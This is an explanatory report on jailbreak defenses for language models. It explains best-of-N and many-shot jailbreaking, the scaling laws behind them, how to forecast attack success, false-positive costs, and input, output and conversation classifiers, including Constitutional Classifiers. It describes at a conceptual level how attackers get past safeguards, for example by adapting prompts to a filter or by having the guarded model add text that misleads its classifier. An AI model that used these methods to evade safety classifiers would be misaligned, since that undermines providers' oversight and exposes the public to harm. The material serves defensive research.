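# Deployment defenses against repeated-attempt and long-context jailbreaks

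## How repeated attempts and long prompts defeat safety training

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a language model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. Companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have two broad ways to prevent this. They can train the model to refuse, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. They can also use deployment defenses, which are safeguards placed around the model while it is in service. These include input and output filters, usage limits and account monitoring.

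Providers need deployment defenses because safety training leaves gaps that attackers can exploit with very little skill. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends many random variations of one harmful request until one succeeds. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then adds the real request.

### What safety training changes

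A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, while at one it uses the probabilities as the model computed them. At ordinary settings, asking the same question twice will usually produce two different answers.

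Safety training changes these probabilities. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, which contains plenty of harmful material. Its developer then trains it on example conversations in which an assistant behaves well (supervised fine-tuning), and rewards helpful and harmless replies while penalizing harmful ones (reinforcement learning). *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) describes the effect as raising the odds of safe completions over unsafe ones. Unsafe completions become unlikely, but their probability stays above zero.

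Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, 100 times each. In the main benchmark, where the model was asked only once, none of their three evaluation methods counted any answer as a success. Over 100 tries, half of the requests drew an answer that one of those methods, which scores how specific and convincing a reply is, counted as harmful. The paper describes the model's safety as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

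The 50% figure is uncertain because the evaluator was a language model whose accuracy the experiment did not establish, and picking the worst of 100 answers gives it 100 chances to err. A cruder check, which only looked for stock refusal phrases, gave 100%, although some of those answers were incoherent or off topic. Llama 2 is also an old model. Still, a single refusal is weak evidence that the next attempt will also fail.

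### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Varying the wording of a request exploits this faster than repeating it verbatim, because the chance of a refusal depends on the exact sequence of tokens in the prompt. A misspelling or an odd capital letter splits a word into different tokens, even though a person would read both versions as the same request. The chance of a refusal usually changes a little as a result, and occasionally a lot.

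*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) automated repeated attempts. The program randomly changed characters in a request while keeping it legible, sent it to the model, and had a second model grade the answer. It repeated this until an answer was graded harmful or it reached its limit on attempts. The researchers tested 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and reviewed the apparent successes by hand. With up to 10,000 variations per request, they got harmful answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they sent each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, unaltered, they got harmful answers to 0.6%.

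Most of the successes came within the first hundred variations, which were enough for 41% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, at a cost of about $9 for GPT-4o. The same approach worked on images and audio, and the peer-reviewed version that Hughes and colleagues published in 2025 adds reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The results are for 2024 models, and the bar for success was fairly low, since an answer counted if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. The experiment also didn't test every defense a provider might deploy. For Google's Gemini models, the researchers switched off the optional safety filter, as an attacker would.

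Several follow-up experiments in the same paper help explain why the method works:

- With 500 attempts each, varied prompts succeeded 3.5 times as often as unaltered ones on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22 times as often on GPT-4o, so the variation does much more than resampling alone.
- Setting the temperature to zero lowered the final success rate by anywhere from 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Even at that setting the commercial services did not always return the same answer to the same prompt.
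- When the researchers re-sent text prompts that had already succeeded, at temperature one, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time.
- They found no meaningful link between the changes that worked and the content of the request.

Best-of-N therefore works mostly by giving the attacker more random tries, so blocking the particular strings that succeeded earlier does little to stop the next batch. The success rate rises smoothly with the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues fit a power law to this rise, but Biroli disputes it.

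### What tests of newer models show

The plain method still works on small models that have no added defenses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, reran it with 100 attempts per request on three open-weight models and got harmful answers to 89% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 92% on Qwen2.5 7B and 62% on Gemma 2 9B. Individual attempts succeeded far less often, between about 4% and 17% of the time. A safety report that gives only the average success rate per attempt therefore understates how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

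Results from a single attempt can also mislead about which attack is more dangerous. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared random character changes with another attack, ADV-LLM, on GPT-4.1-mini. The random changes did worse on the first attempt but had overtaken ADV-LLM by the fifteenth.

On commercial models of 2025 and 2026, how well repeated attempts work depends heavily on the attack and the company. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an adaptive attack on Claude Sonnet 4 that succeeded 12% of the time on a single try and 44% of the time with its full query budget. Three other attacks on the same model never succeeded more than 5% of the time, however many queries they used.

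Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's recent models with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. An attacking model that rewrote its prompts in response to refusals had success rates of 8.5% on Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on the newer Fable 5.1. The newest model had the highest rate, but Franco tested it with a different attacking model, which makes the comparison less reliable.

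Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, looked instead for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as single techniques that work on more than 75% of requests in a forbidden domain. Their team at FAR.AI, a safety research organization, tried 1,000 random combinations of known tricks in July 2026. They found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of about $58 and $278 each, respectively. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even after experts assembled 500 more combinations. However, they left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, the kind that succeeded most often in Franco's test.

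None of these studies repeats the original 10,000-variation procedure on a current frontier model, so no newer figures directly update the old 89% and 78%. Tests through a commercial service also measure training and deployment defenses together, so a refusal by Fable 5 may come from its weights, a filter, or both. The newer results support only the narrower conclusion that the best-defended systems now stop nearly all fixed attacks and that an attacker who keeps adjusting still gets some answers.

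### Many-shot jailbreaking and in-context learning

Many-shot jailbreaking can work with a single request if it is long enough, whereas Best-of-N needs many requests. Many-shot jailbreaking became practical as models' context windows grew, where the context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some held a million or more, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

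In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, the research paper behind that post, Anil, Durmus and colleagues wrote prompts that looked like transcripts of an assistant answering one harmful question after another, with the real request at the end. Each example exchange is called a shot. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five shots but worked consistently with 256. In a test that asked models to endorse malevolent personality traits, about 128 shots were enough for every model they tried, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The examples did not have to be on the same subject as the request. A request involving deception succeeded after examples from all the other harmful categories, but failed when all the examples involved discrimination. An attacker who has no examples on the forbidden subject can therefore still use the method if the examples are varied enough.

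Long prompts probably defeat safety training through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights. Users value this ability. For example, a model shown twenty customer complaints, each labeled with the right department, will usually label the twenty-first correctly. When the examples are compliant answers to harmful requests, the model continues that pattern too. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) gives a more mechanical account, in which each added example moves the model's internal representation of the request further from the region associated with refusal.

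Anil and colleagues found a regularity in how fast this happens. They measured the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply: the logarithm of its probability, with the sign reversed. A reply that is certain scores zero, and less likely replies score higher. This quantity falls as a power of the number of shots:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n shots)] = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots and E denotes an average over requests. C sets how unlikely the reply is to begin with, α sets how quickly the score falls as examples are added, and K is a floor that remains however long the prompt grows. In an invented case with K = 0, C = 8 and α = ½, quadrupling the number of shots halves the score. The score is 4 with 4 shots, 2 with 16 and 1 with 64, which correspond to probabilities of about 2%, 14% and 37%.

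With K = 0, an attacker needs (C/t)^(1/α) shots to bring the score down to a target t. Anil and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including training against this attack, raised C but left α largely unchanged. In the invented case, doubling C quadruples the number of shots an attacker needs. This helps when the context window is too short for the extra shots, but only delays the attack when they fit.

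Lowering α would be the lasting fix. But performance on harmless tasks follows the same kind of power law, and if the same mechanism produces both, lowering α for jailbreaks could hurt that performance too. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from examples, so they needed fewer of them to be jailbroken.

Later work confirms the basic finding on newer models, though with lower success rates. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) measured success rates from 12.5% to 50% across four models. The basic attack requires access through a programming interface (API), because chat applications such as ChatGPT did not let users insert an invented conversation history when Anil and colleagues tested the attack.

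### Attempts, length, and where a provider can act

An attacker can thus increase both the number of attempts and the length of each prompt, and the two methods combine well. Hughes and colleagues built a 100-shot prompt that, used alone, worked on 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they added random variation to it, they needed 274 attempts to reach a success rate of 74%, compared with about 6,000 using short prompts. This attack uses fewer requests but not less text. If each example runs to a few hundred tokens, 274 such prompts contain several million tokens, far more than 6,000 single-sentence requests. A limit on requests would therefore affect this attacker very differently from a limit on tokens.

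Training has a structural disadvantage against persistence. When attempts arrive as separate conversations, the model handles each of them afresh, with no record of the hundreds it has already refused. The provider can keep that record, and it can act at several points between the user and the model:

- At the account, it can check who is asking, cap how much they send, and suspend them.
- On the incoming prompt, it can run a classifier (a system that scores text as harmful or harmless), reject prompts over a certain length, or rewrite them before the model receives them.
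- At the model, it can read the internal activations during processing for signs of a harmful request, in addition to whatever training has done to the weights.
- On the outgoing answer, it can score the text as the model produces it and stop a harmful reply partway.
- In the stored logs, it can compare requests over days and across accounts, and find a campaign that no single request would reveal.

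## Measuring a defense: attempts needed and harmless requests blocked

Judging a deployment defense requires knowing how many more attempts an attacker needs because of it and how much harmless use it disrupts. A block rate such as "95% of attacks stopped" doesn't measure either. A persistent attacker may still get most of the answers they want, or almost none, depending on which attempts make up the remaining 5%.

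### One request, many attempts

Suppose each attempt at a particular harmful request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.1% of succeeding, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting an answer. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 0.69/p attempts (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), or roughly 690 here, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p, or 3,000.

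The formula only holds if the attempts differ. If a system always returns the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the prompt adds nothing. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts. The typical ratio in their main experiments was between 0.97 and 1.

Errors by an automated grader follow the same formula. A grader that wrongly calls 0.1% of harmless answers harmful will record at least one success on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts, even if every answer was harmless. Biroli had people check answers from a small Qwen model without seeing the automated verdicts. They judged only 14% of the answers flagged by Granite Guardian, a common grader, to be harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the HarmBench grader. Automated and manual results were closer in Nguyen and colleagues' test of Llama 2, at 50%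 and 42%, though the manual review was informal.

### From one request to a power law

Researchers usually report results for a whole set of harmful requests. The attack success rate after N attempts, or ASR@N, is the share of requests that the model answers at least once within N attempts. Since p differs between requests, ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the set.

This average rises much more slowly than the curve for any single request. If a third of the requests in a set have p = 10%, a third have 1% and a third have 0.1%, then ASR@10 is 25%, ASR@100 is 58% and ASR@1,000 is 88%. Each tenfold increase in attempts gets answers to nearly all the remaining requests in one group and many in the next, so the requests left unanswered are mostly the harder ones.

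In real test sets the values of p spread out continuously, and what matters at large N is how many requests have a very small p. Suppose that, for small x, the share of requests with p below x is about k·x^b, where k and b are constants. After N attempts, the requests that still hold out are mostly those with p below about 1/N, and their share is about k·N^(−b). The exact calculation averages (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small, over this spread. It gives the same result with a slightly different constant:

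share of requests still unanswered ≈ a · N^(−b), with a = k · Γ(b + 1)

Γ is the gamma function, which here lies between 0.88 and 1 whenever b is between 0 and 1. The share still unanswered is 1 − ASR@N, and when it is small it nearly equals −log(ASR@N), using natural logarithms. That leads to the power law that Hughes and colleagues had fitted to their Best-of-N data:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a · N^(−b)

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proved this connection. It also proved, under mild conditions, the converse, that if the overall curve follows a power law, the values of p must be concentrated near zero in this way. In the Best-of-N data, the paper found that success on each request followed the single-request formula even though the average followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average success rose faster than any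 power law. The attack had succeeded on every request to that model within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line. The exponent b sets its slope and a sets its intercept. Schaeffer and colleagues' fits for text attacks range from b = 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a = 3.44 and b = 0.31, so every tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR@N).

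### Slope, intercept and ceiling

Consider a defense that multiplies every p by the same constant c. A filter that stops 95% of otherwise successful attempts, whatever the request, has c = 0.05. The chance that N attempts all fail is then (1 − cp)^N. For small p this is close to e^(−cpN), which is also the chance that cN attempts fail without the defense. So

ASR@N with the defense ≈ ASR@(cN) without it

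The attacker needs 1/c times as many attempts to reach any given success rate. With c = 0.05, an attack that took 10,000 attempts now takes 200,000. In the power law, a rises to a · c^(−b) and b stays the same, so the line moves up but keeps its slope. Multiplying the number of attempts by a given factor therefore has the same proportional effect as it did without the defense.

Other defenses might set p to zero for some requests and leave it unchanged for the rest. A filter that recognizes a topic however the attacker spells it would come close to this. If a defense sets p to zero for a share s of the requests, ASR@N rises toward 1 − s as the attacker makes more attempts but never exceeds it.

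Both kinds of defense can have the same block rate. The table applies each kind to the fitted curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming the fully blocked requests are no easier or harder than the others.

| | After 1,000 attempts | After 10,000 | After 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 67% | 82% | 93% |
| Every p multiplied by 0.05 | 36% | 61% | 82% |
| p set to zero for 95% of requests | 3% | 4% | 5% |

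The fit is slightly too high here, since the measured rate after 10,000 attempts was 78%, but this doesn't affect the comparison. Both defenses would show the same twentyfold improvement in a test with one attempt per request, so distinguishing them requires many attempts on each request.

No test can show that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is exactly zero. If 1,000 attempts on a request all fail, p could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding within another 250 attempts.

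A defense can also change b if it reduces small chances proportionally more than large ones. Suppose it replaced every p with p². A 10% chance would become 1%, and a 0.1% chance would become one in a million. This would halve b, and an attacker who had needed 1,000 attempts would need about a million.

There is little evidence about which defenses change the slope. In an online reply to a reader, one of the Best-of-N authors said that circuit breaking seemed to change it a bit. Circuit breaking is a training method that disrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce harmful content. The author contrasted it with training against many-shot attacks, which moved only the intercept. The author also expected classifiers on inputs and outputs to change the slope significantly, but the team had not yet run that experiment.

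The comparison for circuit breaking is also shaky, because it used Llama 3, one version of which did not follow a power law in the first place. But another result in the original paper supports the same conclusion. A defense that multiplied every p by the same constant would leave the requests in the same order of difficulty. Hughes and colleagues found that most pairs of models agreed fairly well on this order, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement). The circuit-breaking model's correlations with the others were only 0.3 to 0.5. Circuit breaking seems to have protected some requests much more than others, although the attack still succeeded on 52% of requests overall.

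### Forecasting a large attack from a small test

Sending 10,000 attempts for every request is expensive, so several teams have tried to predict the result from fewer. The obvious method, estimating p for each request and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^N, systematically underestimates the risk. A request that fails 100 times out of 100 gets an estimate of zero and is counted as safe no matter how many attempts are made, even if each attempt actually has a one in 300 chance of succeeding.

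Feng and colleagues instead estimate how p is spread over the whole set of requests. They make n attempts per request and count the successes. They then fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, in a way that allows for luck in the small counts. Near zero, a beta distribution follows a power law, which supplies the exponent b. Finally, they extrapolate from the success rate they measured:

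ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^b

Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and b = 0.3. Ten times as many attempts would halve the 40% that still fail, so the forecast success rate for 1,000 attempts is 80%.

They tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two automated graders. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. When they attacked GPT-4.1-mini with random character changes, the actual ASR@1,000 was 92.6%, compared with their prediction of 89.4% and the obvious method's 77.2%.

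The formula also works in reverse, to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate. This is more useful for judging a defense, because the ratio of the estimates with and without the defense is 1/c. Using 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that random character changes would need 466 attempts to reach 95% on Llama 3.1 8B, and the true number was 484. In two other cases, they predicted 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 320 and 223.

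It is less clear how far such forecasts can be extrapolated. Hughes and colleagues extrapolated from 1,000 attempts to up to 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 points, but their forecasts were consistently too low for the models that proved most vulnerable. Nine of Feng and colleagues' twelve forecasts for 1,000 attempts were also too low.

Biroli's explanation is that there is no fixed exponent. In his model, the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, which has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires. The apparent exponent then grows with N, so a straight line fitted to the early attempts will underestimate how many requests succeed after more attempts. On small Qwen models, he measured the exponent rising from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. He also fitted his model and the beta method to 100 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000. His model's estimates of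 the share of requests still unanswered were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the beta method's were off by a factor of 1.7 on one language model and nearly 2 on the other.

His evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly from an attack that adds noise inside the model, which an outsider can't do to a commercial service. But the forecasts for larger models err in the direction he predicts, so power-law forecasts of a very large attack are probably best read as lower estimates. This dispute doesn't affect the rule that a uniform cut in p multiplies the attempts by 1/c, because the rule holds for any spread of small p values.

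A more serious problem for testing deployment defenses is that a beta distribution can't represent a group of requests with p exactly zero. Its forecast therefore always rises toward 100%, even if slowly. If a filter keeps the success rate below some ceiling, the method would eventually predict far too much success.

### Why fixed attacks overstate security

Researchers often test a defense against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks, which measures c for that collection only. For example, a filter might miss one style of wording, which a fixed attack uses once in every 20 attempts. The filter stops the other 19, so c = 0.05 and the attacker appears to need 200,000 attempts instead of 10,000. An adaptive attacker, who knows of the defense and changes the attack in response, would learn which style gets past the filter and use only that. This would bring c close to 1, and the attacker would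 need close to 10,000 attempts, plus the attempts it takes to find that style.

Many published results have not held up against adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defenses and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. A result against a fixed attack is therefore best read as an upper limit on a defense's security.

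A stronger attack can also change the shape of the curve. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) showed mathematically that the share of requests still unanswered shrinks as a power law in the number of attempts when some requests are almost perfectly safe. If the attack has at least some fixed chance of succeeding on every request, that share shrinks exponentially.

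This change appeared in tests of Llama 3.2 3B. Without an attack, the model was almost certain to answer most requests safely. Adding text from GCG, a program that searches for strings of tokens that weaken refusals, lowered the chance of a safe answer to about 90% even for the hardest requests. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding on the hardest request within 7 attempts and a 99% chance within 44. Biroli thinks some reported switches to exponential growth only reflect small test sets, in which the single hardest request eventually dominates the average. Either way, a slope measured with one attack is a poor guide to how well the same system will resist a better attack.

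### What a defense costs legitimate users

A provider can make attacks harder by blocking more requests. A classifier flags a request, recording that it may be harmful, when the request's score exceeds a threshold the provider chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. A claim about how many attempts an attack needs therefore means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests flagged at the same threshold.

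A provider could truthfully report very different false positive rates for the same filter, depending on whether it counts requests, conversations or users. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and each flag is independent. The chance of at least one false flag is 2% in a conversation of 20 requests, and 63% over a month for a user who sends 1,000 requests. Both figures come from 1 − (1 − p)^N, the same formula that gives an attacker's chance of at least one success in N attempts, with the false positive rate as p and the number of requests as N.

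In practice, false flags are probably not independent. A toxicology student's questions may set off a filter every day, while someone who uses the model to plan meals never sees a warning. Fewer users then get flags than the formula suggests, but those who do get many more, and an average over all traffic doesn't show this. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about defenses against deception, recommends testing each attack alongside harmless cases that look similar. For jailbreaks, this would mean testing harmless chemistry questions as well as small talk.

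Providers can reduce the harm by waiting for several flags before they act against a user. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that requiring more flags quickly lowers the share of innocent people affected, but that more real offenders go undetected once the number required exceeds what they would typically collect.

Wrongly blocked requests are only one of the costs:

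- Added delay is the extra time a user waits. A filter that must finish reading the prompt before the model starts will delay the first word of the answer. A filter on the output may hold back each stretch of text until it has scored it.
- Computing cost is the extra processing that the defense needs. It is easiest to compare as a percentage of what the model itself uses, because a fixed cost that is trivial for a large model could double the price of a small one.
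- Lost capability covers harmless tasks that the system now does worse or can't do at all. The user may have a document that exceeds a length limit, for example, or a prompt whose meaning changed when the system rewrote it. Some providers use fallback, which means sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. This replaces a refusal with a worse answer, so a count of refusals would miss the cost.

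Delay and added computation can affect all users, including those whose requests are never flagged. Lost capability is harder to measure because evaluators must run the same harmless tasks with and without the defense and compare the quality of the results.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even if a filter has a very low false positive rate, most of its flags can be wrong when the base rate, the share of all requests that are attacks, is low. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives an example with 100,000 interactions, of which 0.1% are attacks. The defense catches 90% of the 100 attacks, or 90, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 99,900 harmless interactions, or about 100, so only 47.4% of its flags are correct.

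The next table repeats this calculation for other base rates and false positive rates per request, with the filter still assumed to catch 90% of attacks. Each cell gives the share of flags that are correct.

| Attacks as a share of requests | 1% of harmless requests flagged | 0.1% flagged | 0.01% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

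When a filter's false positive rate roughly equals the share of requests that are attacks, about half its flags are correct. If attacks are a tenth as common, about nine in ten flags are wrong. Catching more attacks barely helps. With one attack in 10,000 requests and a false positive rate of 0.1%, only 9% of flags would be correct even if the filter caught every attack.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that a system for detecting intruders on a network needs a very low false alarm rate to be useful, because intrusions are rare. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers still did not clearly understand how low this rate must be.

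The harm done by wrong flags depends on what a flag triggers. A provider can tolerate nine false alarms for every real attack if a flag only leads to a slower, more careful check, but not if it closes an account. A provider can also make each flag more reliable by applying its strictest filters only to subjects where attacks are more common, such as pathogens, because the base rate is higher there. Since providers rarely know the true base rate, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* advises them to report the share of correct flags over a range of plausible base rates.

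Repeated attempts shift these odds in the provider's favor. If a filter flags 90% of attempts, a best-of-N attacker who makes 10,000 attempts from one account will trigger about 9,000 flags. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless user who sends 1,000 requests will trigger about one. A single flag is weak evidence of an attack, but thousands of flags on one account are very unlikely to come from harmless use.

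## Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A provider can run a classifier on the prompt, on the answer, or on the two together, and each position leaves different gaps:

- An input classifier scores the prompt before the model answers it. It can stop a request before the model writes anything, but its score has to predict from the prompt alone whether the answer would be harmful. An innocent-looking question can still draw a dangerous answer.
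- An output classifier scores the answer without the prompt. Misspellings, role-play and invented examples in the prompt make no difference to the score unless they also change the answer. However, the classifier can miss an answer that only makes sense alongside the prompt, such as one written in a code that the prompt defined.
- A whole-conversation classifier, which researchers also call a transcript or exchange classifier, scores the prompt and the answer together. It can catch coded answers that an output classifier would miss, but it has more text to process.

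None of the three has access to a user's other conversations, so an attacker who splits a task across several conversations may get each piece past all of them.

### What an identical prompt gains

An input classifier is usually deterministic, so if it blocks a prompt once, it will block that prompt every time. However, the model's answers to the same prompt vary, so each attempt gives an output classifier a new text to judge and another chance to miss something.

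Suppose a prompt draws a harmful answer with probability p, and the output classifier misses a share m of those answers. If the input classifier lets the prompt through, the chance of at least one success in N identical attempts is

1 − (1 − pm)^N

If the input classifier blocks the prompt, the attacker's chance of success is zero for any number of attempts N. If the prompt gets through, with p = 1% and m = 5%, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,400 attempts.

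This assumes that the output classifier's misses are independent. If it can't decode a certain cipher, it may miss every answer in that cipher, and then it barely slows the attacker down. Some input classifiers are language models that write out a verdict, so their results are partly random. Resending a blocked prompt can get it through, unless the provider combines several verdicts or stores the first one.

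Best-of-N jailbreaking changes the prompt on each attempt, so even a deterministic input classifier classifies new text every time. The attacker needs a variation that gets past the classifier and also gets a harmful answer from the model.

### Tests against Best-of-N

*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) tested an input classifier designed for this situation. The system asks a language model whether a prompt is dangerous or looks like a jailbreak. It asks 5 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 25 times with the smaller and less consistent Llama 3 8B. Each "yes" adds two points and each "no" subtracts one. The system blocks the prompt if the total is positive, which happens when more than a third of the answers are "yes".

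With either model, the system blocked all 1,045 prompts in a published collection of successful jailbreaks from the original Best-of-N experiments. The team also ran its own Best-of-N attack on Llama 3 8B and randomly sampled 1,000 of the successful prompts. The Claude version blocked 99.9% of them and the Llama version 99.8%. When asked to evaluate the prompts instead of answering them, Llama 3 8B could therefore recognize nearly all the ones that had worked on it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that this is hard for an attacker to avoid, because a prompt clear enough for the model to answer is also clear enough for a classifier to judge.

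They expect the filter to miss a roughly constant share of prompts, which would make Best-of-N about 500 times harder without changing the exponent of its power law. An attack that took 10,000 attempts would then take 5 million. But this is an extrapolation from prompts that the team had generated beforehand, without the filter in place. There are several reasons to treat it cautiously:

- The Llama version missed only 2 of the 1,000 successful prompts. The 95% confidence interval for its block rate runs from 99.28% to 99.98%, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 140 to several thousand.
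- A random sample of successes contains mostly requests that the model answers easily. It says little about the hard requests, which determine the slope at large N.
- The Llama version also missed 2 of 159 harmful requests in their original wording, a higher rate than for the scrambled ones. The scrambling itself seems to make a prompt look suspicious, so an attacker with a less conspicuous method would face a weaker filter.

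The false positive rate per request is similarly uncertain. The Claude version blocked none of 250 ordinary prompts and the Llama version blocked one, but a sample this small can't rule out a rate of 1%.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, reports that general-purpose classifiers also work well against Best-of-N. Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, cut the attack's success rate by 98% on Mistral 7B and by 100% on Llama 3 8B, both small open-weight models. A detector that reads the model's hidden states cut it by 100% on both. The undefended rates were only 23% and 11%, so there were few successes to prevent.

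Llama Guard did much worse against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to refusals. It cut PAIR's success rate by 25% on Mistral and not at all on Llama. PAIR is probably harder to filter because a rewritten prompt can hide the meaning of a request, while the random misspellings in Best-of-N leave it easy to recognize. A filter that nearly eliminates Best-of-N may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who switches methods.

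### Failure in a narrow domain

Harmful requests are difficult to block partly because the category is so broad. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tried to make the problem as easy as possible by forbidding only help with building a bomb. They counted an answer as harmful only if human judges found that it gave actionable details well beyond what Wikipedia contains.

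The researchers calculated what share of ordinary requests each classifier would refuse if its threshold were low enough to stop every successful jailbreak they had found. They considered a classifier broken if that share exceeded 5%.

All five existing classifiers passed a test with 321 known jailbreaks, but each failed against at least one attack designed with the classifier in mind. The strongest, GPT-4o prompted to judge outputs, could stop the known jailbreaks, PAIR and a set of hand-written prompts while refusing at most 0.24% of ordinary requests. The researchers then got the guarded model to add text to its answer that was meant to mislead the classifier. To stop this attack, GPT-4o would have had to refuse every ordinary request.

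Wang and colleagues then built their own whole-conversation classifier. It used GPT-4o to work through a checklist and blocked the conversation if GPT-4o's output departed from the expected format. Volunteers found six ways past it in more than 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used these to improve its instructions. It stopped the adaptive attacks, but one of the 321 known jailbreaks consistently got through. The researchers could not fix this by lowering a threshold because the classifier gave a yes-or-no answer rather than an adjustable score.

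The defense stopped 320 of 321 attacks, or 99.7%, about the same rate as Armstrong and colleagues' filter achieved on scrambled prompts. The one attack that succeeded was a prompt that an attacker could use repeatedly. The attackers in this experiment had more information than most outsiders would, including the classifiers' instructions and token probabilities, and the models date from 2024. Even so, narrowing the forbidden subject did not remove the need to anticipate new attack methods.

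### Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, a team at Anthropic reported much better results from classifiers that it had trained specifically for this job. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built them in five steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. In the example for chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.
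2. They had a language model without safety training write questions on all these subjects, followed by answers. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. They translated and paraphrased these examples and combined them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers would learn to recognize a subject in disguise. They also had a language model invent new attacks, including long prompts and conversations with several turns.
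4. They added large collections of harmless text to reduce false positives.
5. They fine-tuned one language model as an input classifier and another as an output classifier.

If a new threat emerges, the provider can edit the list and generate new training data without waiting to collect real attacks. The list of permitted subjects matters as much as the list of forbidden ones, because the classifiers learn from it where the boundary lies.

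After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer there. The user doesn't have to wait for the full answer to be checked, but may see a harmless opening before the answer breaks off.

Training a classifier to score an answer at every token is difficult because each example has only one label, for the whole answer. The team first trained the classifier to predict that label at every token. They then gradually shifted to training on its highest estimate so far, because a single high score stops an answer in deployment.

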